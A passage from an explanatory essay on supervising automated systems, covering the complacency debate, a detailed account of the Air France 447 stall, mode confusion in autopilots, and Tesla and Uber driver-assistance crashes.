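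A simple model illustrates the argument. Suppose that each check costs an amount *c* in time taken from other work, that faults occur at an average rate of *λ* per hour, and that an unnoticed fault does damage worth *d* per hour. A supervisor who checks every *T* hours pays *c/T* per hour for the checks. A fault goes unnoticed for *T*/2 hours on average, which adds *λdT*/2. The total cost is lowest when

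*T* = √(2*c* / *λd*)

If the fault rate *λ* falls to a hundredth of its old value, the best interval between checks becomes 10 times longer. A supervisor who checks that much less often is behaving sensibly, but will take 10 times as long on average to notice a fault.

In the model, damage builds up steadily, as it might with a slow leak in a process plant. On a road, a delay may do no harm for two or three seconds and then kill someone. A person who looks down for longer than that, as Vasquez repeatedly did, can miss the whole opportunity to act. This is hard to justify as the best way to supervise a test car, given any reasonable value for a pedestrian's life. Moray and Inagaki's objection is much stronger for a plant operator who no longer checks a gauge every few minutes.

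Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, went further and questioned whether complacency explains anything. They called it a folk model, an everyday idea presented as science, and made three criticisms:

1. It replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea down into things that researchers can measure. "The pilot missed the signal" becomes "the pilot was complacent".
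2. Nobody can prove it wrong. If a missed signal is the only evidence of complacency, then every missed signal confirms it.
3. People stretch it to cover situations that it was never meant for.

Aerossurance's examples support the third criticism. Investigators and pilots have used "complacency" to describe a police helicopter flight that carried on in worsening conditions, a mistake in calculating an airliner's take-off performance, and an organisation's approach to sports parachuting. As the article describes them, none of these was mainly a failure to watch an automatic system.

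Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to focus more on what people do and less on inferred states of mind. In *The ironies of human factors*, they attributed the field's troubles to a habit of treating people as components of a work system, an idea they traced to the mechanical philosophy of the eighteenth century and earlier.

Raja Parasuraman, who had led the 1993 experiment, replied with Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens in 2008. They defended three related ideas, situation awareness (knowing what is going on), mental workload and trust, so their reply applies to complacency only by extension. They argued that researchers can measure such states through behaviour, bodily signals and questionnaires, separately from task performance. They thought it made no sense to ask whether such an idea is true or false, because it is a tool that should be judged by whether it helps to predict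 what people will do.

*Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* (2014) largely accepted this defence but pointed out that it holds only if the measurement that defines the idea is good. The article found that a workload questionnaire developed at NASA had become almost synonymous with workload itself. It suggested that the questionnaire had spread mostly because it was already popular, and that researchers had left known problems with it uncorrected.

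The 1993 experiment partly answers the criticism that complacency is untestable. Parasuraman and colleagues changed the pattern of reliability and found a difference in detection, when they could have found none. But they also used detection as their evidence for complacency, so the result does not show how the pattern of reliability affected detection. People might have checked the system less often, or checked it just as often but taken in less.

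To separate the views, researchers would need to record how often each person checks the system before it fails and compare this with the best rate for the task. Complacency would be a useful explanation if people who had come to check too rarely missed more failures, but only a label for the outcome if people who checked at the best rate missed just as many. The Munich study recorded both gaze and reactions, but Nkusi and colleagues did not analyse in detail whether the people who looked away more were the ones who reacted late.

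Tempe is unusual because a camera recorded the supervisor's gaze for the whole trip, so the evidence of poor monitoring does not depend on the crash. The recording cannot show whether the car's reliability caused her inattention. Video from Vasquez's earlier shifts, if Uber kept any, could have helped answer that. If she had looked down as often on her first trip alone as on her last, months of uneventful driving would not explain the habit.

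## Loss of the autopilot and an unrecognised stall: Air France 447, 2009

The pilots of Air France 447 noticed at once when the autopilot disconnected, and the BEA found no sign of drowsiness in the cockpit recording. The engines and flight controls were working normally, but the aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection.

The aircraft, an Airbus A330, was flying overnight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 216 passengers and 12 crew. It carried three pilots so they could take turns resting. The captain left the cockpit just before 2:02 a.m. Universal Time. The junior copilot, aged 32, was flying from the right-hand seat. He had 2,936 flying hours, 807 of them on this type. The senior copilot, aged 37, had 6,547 hours, 4,479 of them on the type. He had taken the captain's seat on the left, and his job was to monitor the flight and deal with any faults.

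The junior copilot was uneasy about a belt of tropical storms ahead. He had suggested several times that they climb above the cloud, but the captain had preferred to wait. At about 2:08 the copilots turned 12 degrees left, probably to avoid something on the weather radar, and slowed slightly.

### How ice gave a false speed

An airliner measures its speed through the air with Pitot probes, small tubes that face forwards. Oncoming air raises the pressure inside them. Computers compare this total pressure with the static pressure, the pressure of the surrounding air. A larger difference means a higher speed. The A330 has three probes and three separate speed calculations, so the computers can reject one bad reading if the other two agree.

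Ice crystals can defeat this arrangement because one cloud can block several probes at once. The probes are heated, but in dense cloud crystals can collect inside a tube faster than the heater can clear them. The total pressure reading then falls towards the static pressure, so the indicated speed falls even though the aircraft has not slowed down. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two.

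In cruise, a speed reading that is too low also makes the altitude reading wrong, because the computers correct the static pressure by an amount that depends on speed. In the BEA's example, an A330 flying at 272 knots and 35,000 feet would show 97 knots and about 34,700 feet.

### Stalling at high altitude

A wing's lift depends partly on its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. Lift increases with this angle up to a maximum and then decreases, and the wing stalls beyond the maximum. For level flight, the BEA gives this equation:

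*mg* = *K* × *P* × *C* × *M*²

The left side is the aircraft's weight, *K* is a constant for the aircraft, *P* is the static pressure and *M* is the Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound). *C*, the lift coefficient, increases with the angle of attack until the stall. If the aircraft slows down, *C* and therefore the angle of attack must increase to support the same weight. At high altitude the air is thinner and *P* is smaller, so the wing is already closer to a stall. At Mach 0.8 in cruise, the A330's angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the level that sets off the stall warning.

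The A330's pilots could see pitch, the angle of the nose above the horizon, but had no direct display of angle of attack. The two are equal in level flight, but in a steep descent the air comes from below, so the angle of attack can be very large while the pitch looks ordinary. *Time to Reflect* (Rosenkrans, 2012) quotes Léopold Sartorius, a BEA investigator, as saying that the thrust and pitch readings alone did not make it easy to see that the aircraft was stalling.

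### Alternate law

A pilot flies the A330 with a sidestick, a small stick beside the seat. It sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces according to a set of rules called a control law. In normal law, the computers keep the angle of attack below the angle at which the wing stalls, even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back.

This protection depends on good speed data. If the speed the computers are using falls by more than 30 knots in one second, or if they can't find two readings that agree, they switch to alternate law. In the version Air France 447 entered, a warning replaced the protection against stalling. The aircraft also responded differently to sideways movements of the stick, but its response to forward and backward movements was almost unchanged.

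On a conventional aircraft, a pilot has to pull back harder to hold the nose up as the speed falls, which is a useful cue that the aircraft is slowing. The A330 in alternate law needed no extra pull because it adjusted its own trim, the setting of the tail surface that holds the nose up or down. After the continuous stall warning began, the tail surface moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute and stayed there. The BEA thought the missing cue could have contributed to the junior copilot's failure to recognise the approaching stall.

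### From disconnection to impact

| Time | Altitude | Pitch | Angle of attack | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 35,000 feet | About 2.5° in steady cruise | About 2.5° in steady cruise | Autopilot disconnects |
| 2:10:49 | About 37,500 feet | Just over 6° | Just under 5° | The climb has slowed |
| 2:10:51 | About 37,500 feet | 7° and rising | About 6° | Continuous stall warning begins |
| Soon after 2:11:06 | About 38,000 feet | 16° | 16° | Highest point |
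| About 2:11:42 | About 35,000 feet | No more than 15° | More than 40° | Captain returns |
| 2:14:28 | Sea level | 16.2° | Above 35° in every valid reading since the captain's return | Impact |

The cruise angle of attack is an inference from the pitch, since the aircraft was flying level.

When the autopilot disconnected, a gust rolled the aircraft to the right by about 8 degrees. The junior copilot said he had the controls. He moved the stick left and right almost to its limits, and also pulled it back. Within about ten seconds the nose was 11 degrees above the horizon, and the climb rate reached 7,000 feet a minute. In a simulation of roughly the first 50 seconds with the stick left alone, the aircraft rolled gradually, but its pitch and altitude changed little.

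At 2:10:16 the senior copilot said they had lost the speeds, and mentioned alternate law. The junior copilot also noticed the bad speed readings, so the pilots had identified the faulty measurement within 11 seconds. The next step was the procedure for unreliable airspeed, in which the crew switches off the automatic systems and sets a known pitch and thrust. Neither copilot called for it, and other crews in similar icing rarely used it either.

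The senior copilot read out fault messages and switched on the wing anti-icing. He noticed the climb at about 2:10:27 and told his colleague to go back down. The junior copilot lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. At 2:10:36 the left-hand display again showed the correct speed, which was 223 knots, about 50 knots less than before the climb. The aircraft had actually slowed, because it was trading speed for height.

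The climb had slowed by 2:10:49, and the senior copilot had gone back to working on the faults. He switched the right-hand display to another source to give his colleague a better speed reading, but the original source was about to recover, so the switch prolonged the false reading. He then began calling the captain.

The stall warning started again at 2:10:51, this time continuously. The junior copilot set maximum thrust and pulled back. Within seconds the aircraft began to shake, probably from buffet, the vibration caused by disturbed airflow over the wings near a stall. Neither pilot mentioned the warning or the shaking. About 15 seconds later all three speed displays were valid and showed 185 knots. The aircraft reached its highest point and began to fall.

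At 2:11:37 the senior copilot took control, but his colleague took it back almost at once without saying so. The captain entered the cockpit five seconds later. The copilots told him they had lost control and had tried everything. The aircraft was descending at about 10,000 feet a minute with its engines near full power, and the stall warning stopped within seconds. The junior copilot then reduced the engines to idle.

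At 2:13:32 he said they were approaching 10,000 feet. About 15 seconds later both copilots were moving their sticks at the same time, and he told his colleague to take the controls. A warning that they were close to the surface sounded at 2:14:17. The last recorded values show the aircraft falling at 10,912 feet a minute, or about 108 knots, while moving forwards at 107 knots. It was therefore descending at about 45 degrees with its nose 16 degrees up. If there was little wind, the air was meeting the wings at an angle of roughly 60 degrees.

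### The message that never appeared

The A330's flight-control computers had a check designed to detect the blockage of several Pitot probes, and it correctly triggered the change to alternate law. The aircraft automatically generated a maintenance message for engineers that identified the Pitot probes, but it displayed no message in the cockpit that the measured speeds disagreed.

The central message screen listed the consequences of the fault: the autopilot and automatic thrust control were off, and the aircraft was in alternate law with protections lost. The screen had only seven lines for messages, and higher-priority messages quickly replaced others. The senior copilot read the messages out in a disorganised way.

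The screen also gave a maximum speed of 330 knots or Mach 0.82, but no minimum. The aircraft had been flying at about Mach 0.8, so the upper limit would have seemed close. The BEA thought this could lead pilots to see flying too fast as the main danger and to raise the nose as a precaution, but the aircraft was about to become dangerously slow.

Although the copilots had already said that the speeds were wrong, a clear message could have shown them that the other messages had the same cause. The BEA thought the copilots may have believed that they had several separate failures, which would help explain why they did not start the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

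### Flight director bars that came back with a new target

The flight director is a pair of crossed bars on each pilot's main display. The horizontal bar suggests how far to raise or lower the nose, and the vertical bar suggests how far to roll. If the pilot follows them, the aircraft flies the path selected in the automatic system. On Air France 447 they became misleading in the following way:

1. The computers need at least two valid sets of air data to calculate the bars. When they lost these, the bars disappeared, but the flight director remained switched on.
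2. When two sets became valid again, the bars came back by themselves. The autopilot and automatic thrust would have come back only if a pilot had pressed a button.
3. The bars had originally been set to hold the cruising altitude. From 2:10:26 their target was a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, and from 2:10:47 it was 1,400 feet a minute.
4. A small text display showed the change of target, but neither copilot read it out.

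The new targets seem to have come from the aircraft's rate of climb when the bars returned. The bars could therefore guide the pilot to continue a climb that had begun by mistake.

The flight director bars reappeared four seconds before the continuous stall warning began and indicated a slightly higher nose position. They stayed on the display until 2:11:40, through most of the warning. Had the crew followed the unreliable-airspeed procedure, they would have switched the bars off.

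The BEA thought the bars probably influenced the junior copilot, because the aircraft's pitch stayed close to the one they suggested. But the bars cannot explain his first pull on the sidestick, which came before their target changed to a climb. The pitch was also slightly higher on average than the bars suggested, so he was not simply following them.

The evidence about the bars is indirect. An underwater vehicle found the wreckage 3,900 metres down in April 2011, and the recorders were raised the next month. Rosenkrans notes that they held no record of the bars' positions or of the other information on the junior copilot's display. Investigators had to calculate the positions from other data.

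### A stall warning that stopped when the stall got worse

The stall warning consists of a cricket-like sound, a general warning light and a synthetic voice repeating "stall". It depends on angle-of-attack sensors, which need enough airflow to work, so the computers reject their readings when the measured speed is below 60 knots. The designers intended this partly to prevent false alarms.

During the stall, the measured speeds fell below 60 knots, although the aircraft was moving faster than that. The computers then rejected the angle-of-attack readings, and the stall warning stopped after sounding for 54 seconds. About half a minute later, the junior copilot lowered the nose, which was the right action. The angle of attack decreased, the speed readings recovered and the warning started again, though raising the nose could silence it.

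The stall warning restarted ten times after 2:11:45. At least two of those times, the junior copilot pulled back on the stick and the warning stopped. The recorders do not show whether he was trying to stop it.

This reversal made the captain's task harder, because he arrived just as the warning was stopping and had not seen how the stall began. It probably did not cause the crash, because the aircraft was already so deep in the stall that the BEA thought only a very determined crew with a good understanding of the situation could perhaps have recovered.

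Bad speed data had also cut short the first stall warning. It sounded in two bursts of less than a second each, at 2:10:10 and 2:10:13, when it should have lasted for several seconds. The angle of attack that sets off the warning depends on speed. All the speed readings were probably too low, so the computers used a limit of about 10 degrees, which suits slow flight, instead of the much smaller limit for cruise. The senior copilot asked, "What is that?" A brief, broken warning was easy to dismiss as false, which may have made the later one less believable.

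### An altitude alert over everything else

A separate tone sounded because the aircraft had left its selected altitude. It was on for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnection and the start of the continuous stall warning, including 31 seconds without a break. The stall warning sounded for about two seconds in the same period.

The altitude alert was accurate, and the climb that triggered it was leading to the stall. But the tone did not indicate whether the aircraft was too high or too low, and it made other sounds harder to pick out. The pilots could have silenced it with the unlit Master Warning button. At 2:10:47 one of them pressed the lit Master Caution button next to it. The BEA suggested that this was either a reflex or an attempt to stop the noise.

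The BEA could not rule out that the copilots failed to identify the continuous stall warning among the other sounds. It cited research showing that people with a heavy workload tend to favour what they see over what they hear. But the junior copilot probably heard the warning, whether or not he believed it, because just after it began he set maximum thrust, which is part of the standard response to a stall warning.

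### Why the junior copilot pulled back

The recorders show what the junior copilot did with the stick, but he never said what he was trying to achieve. The BEA offered different explanations for his inputs at different stages of the flight.

| Stage | Possible explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First pull | Shock at the sudden disconnection | The inputs were abrupt and much too large for high altitude |
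| First pull | An attempt to regain lost height | The nose had dropped by 2 degrees, and his display may have shown a false loss of about 300 feet |
| Continued climb | Attention fixed on roll, speed or fault messages | He was making large corrections to the roll |
| Continued climb | Carrying out the climb he had wanted earlier, perhaps without fully realising it | He had suggested climbing several times |
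| Continued climb | The attraction of clear sky | The aircraft was at the edge of the cloud layer |
| Continued climb | Mental overload, or turbulence that hid the effect of his inputs | Consistent with the conditions, but no direct evidence |
| After the stall warning | Following the flight director bars | The pitch stayed close to the calculated position of the bars |
| After the stall warning | Fear of flying too fast | He spoke of an impression of speed, cut the thrust and tried to extend the speedbrakes |
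| After the stall warning | Using the stall response for take-off | He set full thrust, and the 12.5-degree pitch in that procedure is close to what the bars suggested |
| After the stall warning | Belief that the aircraft could not stall | True in normal law, but he never said that he believed it |

The actions in the right-hand column are mostly on record. The motives in the middle column are conjecture. Fear of overspeed is the best supported because it fits both the pilot's words and his actions. But he mentioned speed about 50 seconds after the continuous warning began, so his words are weaker evidence of what he thought when it started. He may also have changed his mind, since maximum thrust is the wrong response to flying too fast.

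The continued pull during the climb is the hardest part to explain. The BEA called the first reaction fairly easy to understand but did not say the same of the continued pull. Rosenkrans reported that Sébastien David, who led the investigation's human-factors group, told a 2012 forum of air safety investigators that the group had given four or five possible explanations for it. The Flight Safety Foundation called the initial steep pitch-up inadvertent, but the BEA left open whether the pulls were deliberate.

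Investigators ruled out with reasonable certainty that a badly positioned seat had caused the pilot to pull the stick back. They found that the seat position suited his build, and the control check before take-off showed that he could move the stick sideways without pulling it back.

### Sidesticks and an unclear chain of command

The senior copilot was supposed to notice and correct his colleague's mistakes. But the A330's two sidesticks are on opposite sides of the cockpit and do not move together, so he could not easily see that the junior copilot was pulling back. It was night and they were in cloud, so they had no visible horizon by which to judge the aircraft's attitude. More than 20 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, he worked out from the instruments that they were climbing.

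Linked controls would have given the monitoring pilot another chance to notice that his colleague was pulling back on the stick. They might not have been enough, because he was concentrating on the fault messages. He had also seen the climb and asked for a descent before he turned back to the faults. The BEA judged that his instructions, though imprecise, would have been sufficient for the moment if his colleague had followed them fully. He probably took the lower pitch as a sign that the problem was being solved.

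The chain of command was weak too. Before the senior copilot came to the cockpit, the captain had implied that the junior copilot would replace him, but he never told the two of them together. The senior copilot had far more experience and held a management post at the airline, and he gradually took the lead. After the autopilot disconnected, he gave the directions even though the junior copilot was formally the captain's replacement.

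Neither copilot took charge of forming a common plan, although the BEA found no conflict between them and did not think they were confused about their formal roles. The senior copilot did not take the controls until 92 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and he lost them again almost immediately. He had spent much of the previous minute trying to bring back the captain.

### Training for a different emergency

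Both copilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a low-altitude simulator exercise during the previous six months. In the exercise, the speed readings went wrong together, so no fault messages appeared, and the crew had to notice that the speed did not fit the pitch and thrust. Air France pilots said they expected the failure and felt little or no surprise during it. On Air France 447, the copilots had many messages, no preparation and a large unexpected roll to correct.

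Their stall training had similar limits. They had learned to recognise an approaching stall in demonstrations at about 10,000 feet, and they knew the warning was coming. The standard response was to reduce the angle of attack and apply full thrust, with little loss of height. At about 37,500 feet the engines had too little spare thrust to solve the problem, so the pilots needed to lower the nose and descend.

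Pilots could not learn to recover from a fully developed stall in simulators either, because simulator designers relied on flight-test data that did not extend that far. Airbus had also written in its crew training manual that the aircraft's protections made training in recovery from unusual attitudes unnecessary. That reasoning held only while the protections were working. Alternate law removed the main protection against stalling, which left pilots to avoid stalls themselves, although their training had assumed they would rarely need to.

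### The BEA's list of causes

The BEA does not assign blame or legal liability. It described the accident as a sequence of six events:

1. The measured speeds became inconsistent, probably because ice crystals blocked the Pitot probes. The autopilot disconnected and the aircraft entered alternate law.
2. Inappropriate control inputs destabilised the flight path.
3. The crew did not connect the loss of the speeds with the right procedure.
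4. The senior copilot noticed the change in flight path late, and the junior copilot did not correct it enough.
5. The crew did not recognise the approaching stall or react at once, and the aircraft left the range of conditions in which it could fly safely.
6. The crew did not diagnose the stall, so they did not take the actions that could have ended it.

It attributed these events partly to the absence of high-altitude training in manual flying and in the unreliable-airspeed procedure, poor teamwork after the initial surprise, and the lack of a clear message about the speeds. It listed several possible reasons why the crew did not respond to the stall warning, including little exposure to stalls in training, the intermittent early warnings, the flight director bars and confusion with overspeed. It also cited weak use of earlier incident reports. Airlines, Airbus and regulators had exchanged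 technical information about icing without recognising that crews were repeatedly failing to use the unreliable-airspeed procedure.

### Should the crew have recognised the stall anyway?

One objection to this emphasis on displays and training is that recognising a stall is a basic flying skill. Pilots learn the principles of recovery in their first few hours of instruction. On Air France 447, a voice repeated "stall" for almost a minute, the aircraft shook, and the altimeter later showed a rapid descent despite high engine power. The BEA wrote that the safety system relied on these signs being intrusive enough to make a crew see its mistake.

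The objection is strongest for the period from about 2:11:06 to 2:11:40. All three speed displays were valid and agreed, the stall warning was sounding continuously, and the nose was unusually high for that altitude. The misleading bars were still visible, but the pilots had enough correct information to identify a stall. The objection is weaker for the period after the warning stopped. The captain in particular had to make sense of a warning that came and went, displays that went blank and colleagues who could not explain what had happened.

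The BEA replied that a safety system cannot rely on a skill that pilots almost never use. It concluded that the warning's design and the pilots' training did not produce the expected response reliably enough. Reports from other crews give this some support, because many who heard a stall warning after losing their airspeed readings in cruise thought it was false. But those warnings were mostly brief. The BEA said that other crews might well fail to react to the first short warning, as the copilots did, but it did not say the same about the continuous warning.

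## Mode confusion: wrong beliefs about what the automation is doing

A supervisor can be alert and watching the right instruments and still act wrongly because they are mistaken about what the automation is doing. When the airspeed readings failed on Air France 447, the plane's computers switched to a mode that no longer prevented a stall, and the junior copilot may have kept flying as if the stall protection were still active.

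A mode is a state of the automation that determines how it responds to a given input or situation. Mode confusion is a supervisor's false belief about which mode the automation is in or what that mode does.

### Two diagrams that drift apart

Engineers often describe a machine with a diagram in which circles represent modes and arrows represent the events that switch the machine between them. An event might be a pilot pressing a button or an aircraft nearing its chosen altitude. The supervisor has something like this diagram in mind, though usually a simpler one, and can predict what the machine will do as long as each event changes the mode in both. Confusion begins when an event changes the machine's mode but not the supervisor's belief about which mode it is in. The supervisor may have missed the event or may not know that it changes the mode.

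*Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) gives an abstract example of a machine with four modes whose user knows of only three. The user's belief about the machine's mode becomes wrong at the second input, but the machine keeps doing what the user expects until the fourth. A supervisor may therefore notice nothing unexpected until well after the event that caused the mismatch, which makes the cause harder to find.

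Bredereke and Lankenau count any mismatch between the machine's behaviour and the user's expectations as mode confusion, unless the user knows that the outcome is uncertain. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, calls such a mismatch an automation surprise. He reserves "mode confusion" for cases where the system is in a different mode from the one its operator assumes.

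### A climb through 5,000 feet

Rushby's main example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulated missions. The MD-88 airliner's autopilot had several climbing modes, including one that held a set rate of climb and one that held a set airspeed. If the pilot had armed a function called altitude capture, it stopped the climb at a chosen altitude. Near that altitude, the autopilot automatically entered a levelling-off mode and disarmed altitude capture because it had already triggered. If the pilot then chose a climbing mode again, the autopilot would no longer stop the climb at the chosen altitude.

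One crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet.

| Event | What the autopilot was doing | What the captain probably believed |
|---|---|---|
| The captain sets 5,000 feet and a climb of about 2,000 feet a minute | Climbing, capture armed | It will stop at 5,000 feet |
| Near 4,000 feet, he switches to climbing at a set airspeed | Climbing, capture armed | It will stop at 5,000 feet |
| Three seconds later, the autopilot changes mode by itself | Levelling off, capture disarmed | It will stop at 5,000 feet |
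| A tenth of a second later, he selects about 4,000 feet a minute | Climbing with no limit | It will stop at 5,000 feet |
| The aircraft passes 5,000 feet | Climbing with no limit | The capture function never armed |

The captain then pressed the altitude-hold button, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. He also misjudged the cause, saying, "Oops, it didn't arm." The function had armed and started to level the aircraft off, but his own adjustment had cancelled this.

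He could not have read the display in the tenth of a second before he made that adjustment. He then had perhaps 15 seconds, judging by the rate of climb, to notice that one small window had changed from "ALT" to blank. According to Rushby, this was the only indication that the autopilot could now climb without limit.

### Searching for confusion by computer

Rushby used the example to show that a computer can find such traps before anyone flies the aircraft. He described the autopilot and a plausible pilot's belief as two simple machines and ran them side by side. The two agree as long as

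*B* = *A* or *L*

where *B* means that the pilot expects the aircraft to stop at the chosen altitude, *A* means that the capture function is armed, and *L* means that the autopilot is levelling off. The program tries every possible order of events and looks for one that breaks the rule. Three steps are enough:

1. The pilot arms the capture function. *A* and *B* are both true, so the rule holds.
2. The aircraft nears the altitude. *A* becomes false but *L* becomes true, so the rule still holds.
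3. The pilot selects a climbing mode. *L* becomes false, and *B* is still true with nothing to support it.

Test pilots can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences, whereas the program checks them all in a simplified form. The method's weak point is the pilot's belief, which nobody can inspect directly and which, Bredereke and Lankenau note, changes as people learn and forget. Rushby answered that a designer needs only a plausible belief, drawn for example from training materials, because a design that contradicts it is likely to confuse somebody. He did not know whether his description fully matched the real autopilot, so his analysis demonstrates the method and is not an audit of the MD-88.

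### Two crashes on approach

Mode confusion also contributed to fatal accidents, such as the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, which killed 87 people. Bredereke and Lankenau write that the pilots intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 1,000 feet a minute. The autopilot was in a mode in which the same digits meant 3,300 feet a minute. It was night and the weather was poor, so the pilots could not see the ground.

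An unexpected mode change led to the 1990 crash at Bangalore. The pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. At that point, the selection also put the aircraft into a descent mode with the engines at idle. The crew discovered this 10 seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover from idle.

In both crashes, the same pilot input could produce different results depending on the mode. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter in the textbook *Behind Human Error*, therefore treats a mode error as a joint breakdown. It requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds to the same input differently in different modes.

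### What airline pilots knew about their autopilots

The account of Bangalore comes from Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*. Their studies of airline pilots, done at Ohio State University, provided much of the early evidence on mode confusion. They began with a survey of Boeing 737-300 pilots, who sent in 28 reports of the automation changing modes without a command. Most often, the pilots had set a rate of climb or descent that would have taken the airspeed out of range, and the automation switched modes to protect it. The aircraft's vertical speed could then change dramatically. Only 135 of the 887 pilots replied, so the survey shows what kinds of surprise occurred but not how common they were.

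Sarter and Woods then tested 20 pilots on a one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator. Fourteen had flown highly automated airliners for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training. Just before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots.

A pilot who aborts a take-off at 40 knots has to disconnect the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, before pulling back the thrust levers. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the levers forward to take-off power, and if the pilot pulls them back, it pushes them forward again. Above that speed, it leaves them where the pilot puts them.

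Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out that step, saying they would pull back the levers, apply reverse thrust and brake. Of the four who gave the right answer at once, one thought the step was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen without it.

Most of the 16 did not understand how the autothrottle worked during take-off, but three understood it and failed to use what they knew. Sarter and Woods called this inert knowledge, meaning that a person can recite a fact but does not recall it when it matters. More classroom teaching about modes might help the first group but not these three.

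The pilots were describing what they would do, and some might have coped better in practice. Two said they could hold the levers back by hand, although Sarter and Woods doubted that a pilot who did not expect the levers to move would think of it. Sarter and Woods also chose situations likely to expose gaps in knowledge. Fewer than six of the pilots had trouble with the routine tasks on the same flight, so the 80 per cent failure rate is a poor guide to ordinary flying.

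Gaps in pilots' knowledge may last because pilots can work for years with a few familiar modes and never meet a situation that shows them what they have misunderstood. One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

The experiment also showed how easily people miss a signal that consists of something disappearing. During the approach, Sarter and Woods switched off the simulated radio beam that guides the descent. An indicator and the flight director bars vanished from the main display, and some pilots took several minutes to notice although they were looking straight at it. The researchers did not time these delays precisely. The blank window in the MD-88 was easy to miss for the same reason.

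### Cancelling Autosteer without meaning to

Tesla's Autopilot can be described as having three states: off, cruise control only, and cruise control with Autosteer. When the driver pushes firmly on the steering wheel, Autosteer switches off, but cruise control keeps the car at speed. If the driver still believes the car is steering itself, nobody is steering, and the car drifts out of its lane.

NHTSA attributed 111 of the crashes in its Autopilot review to this pattern. It studied 55 of them in detail, and in 43 the crash came less than five seconds after the driver's push overrode Autosteer. A car travelling at 65 mph covers about 145 metres in five seconds. In some cases a single push exceeded the override threshold, and in others a series of smaller inputs changed the car's direction. The car typically ran off the road without involving another vehicle.

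Tesla's design left the cruise control on when Autosteer was cancelled, and the steady speed probably helped to hide the change. If the cruise control had also switched off, the car would have begun to slow down, and the driver might have felt that something was different.

The drivers' beliefs are inferred. NHTSA wrote only that they "may have inadvertently or unknowingly" switched Autosteer off, and it named driver disengagement, together with Autopilot's design, as the key contributor. Some drivers may have believed Autosteer was on, while others may have been looking at something else and had no belief about it until the car left the lane. NHTSA's published analysis does not describe what the car displayed or what sounds it made when Autosteer switched off, so it does not help separate the two groups.

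Either way, the mistake would have been less dangerous with the other makers' systems that NHTSA tested. Those systems resumed lane-keeping automatically, so the car returned to the state an inattentive driver would have assumed it was in.

### The crash in Katy, Texas

Shortly after 8 p.m. on 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was inside. The driver told police that he had the self-driving software turned on, the Associated Press reported, so the automation initially appeared to be the cause.

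The car's data showed that the system in use was Full Self-Driving (FSD), not Autopilot. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged FSD but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car went straight through a junction where the road ended and traffic had to turn right, and it was doing more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed.

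Tesla had already published a similar account. Its head of artificial intelligence, Ashok Elluswamy, said that the car reached 73 mph and that the driver was still pressing the accelerator after the crash (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Accounts of the system's state differ. Transport Topics (2026) paraphrased Elluswamy as saying that FSD was not engaged at the time of the crash, but his own words were that the driver "manually overrode" it. The NTSB used both "engaged" and "overrode". These descriptions are consistent if FSD was switched on and the driver's foot was controlling the speed. But the NTSB did not state whether FSD was still steering. If it was, investigators would have to explain why it did not turn right, although the driver's speed might have made the turn impossible. If FSD was not steering, the driver alone was responsible for steering and may not have realised it.

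The NTSB also did not explain why he pressed the pedal. He may have mistaken the accelerator for the brake, which would not be mode confusion. He may have wanted to go faster and expected FSD to keep steering, which would be mode confusion. He may also have accelerated deliberately without relying on FSD, or had a medical problem. He kept pressing the pedal after the impact, which is consistent with all of these explanations. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's account of the police report, he was not drunk.

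Covering Katy, a local news site, pointed out that the preliminary report did not determine the cause of the crash. The evidence rules out the simplest version of the driver's account, in which FSD accelerated the car by itself, but it does not show what he believed FSD was doing.

### How well the idea fits the other accidents

Most of the frontal Tesla crashes involved no unexpected change of mode. Autopilot stayed on and worked as designed. A driver who expected it to brake for a crossing truck knew the mode but was wrong about what it could do. Bredereke and Lankenau's definition covers this mistake, but Rushby's does not. A clearer display of the current mode would not have corrected it, because the driver already knew that Autopilot was on.

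The switch to alternate law on Air France 447 only partly fits Bredereke and Lankenau's definition of mode confusion. An event moved the aircraft into a new mode, but a message announced the change and the senior copilot mentioned it aloud within 11 seconds. The BEA considered it possible that the junior copilot still believed the aircraft could not stall, though nothing he said confirms it. If he did, he had heard the name of the mode without absorbing what it meant. The flight director is a closer match, because it returned with a new target that neither copilot read out. By the time the captain came back, the copilots were telling him that they had lost control. They knew that they did not understand what the aircraft was doing, so they were not confused in Bredereke and Lankenau's sense.

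When the software in Uber's test car in Tempe detected an emergency, it delayed braking for a second and gave the driver no signal. The car had changed state without the driver knowing, which technically fits the definition of mode confusion. But it is misleading to call this the operator's mistake, because no operator, however alert or well trained, could have detected the change. The Volvo's own emergency braking is a better candidate for mode confusion. It was off whenever Uber's system was driving, and if Uber told its drivers that it was always on, as lawyers for the driver, Vasquez, claimed, she had a false belief about it for the whole trip.

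Three Mile Island reverses the usual pattern because the operators' belief changed while the valve's position did not. When the relief valve's light went out, they concluded that the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. The light gave them false feedback about a broken component. The automatic cooling was responding correctly to the loss of coolant and had not switched to a mode they were unaware of. If "mode" included a stuck valve, "mode confusion" would mean any false belief about a machine, and it would explain as little as critics say "complacency" does.

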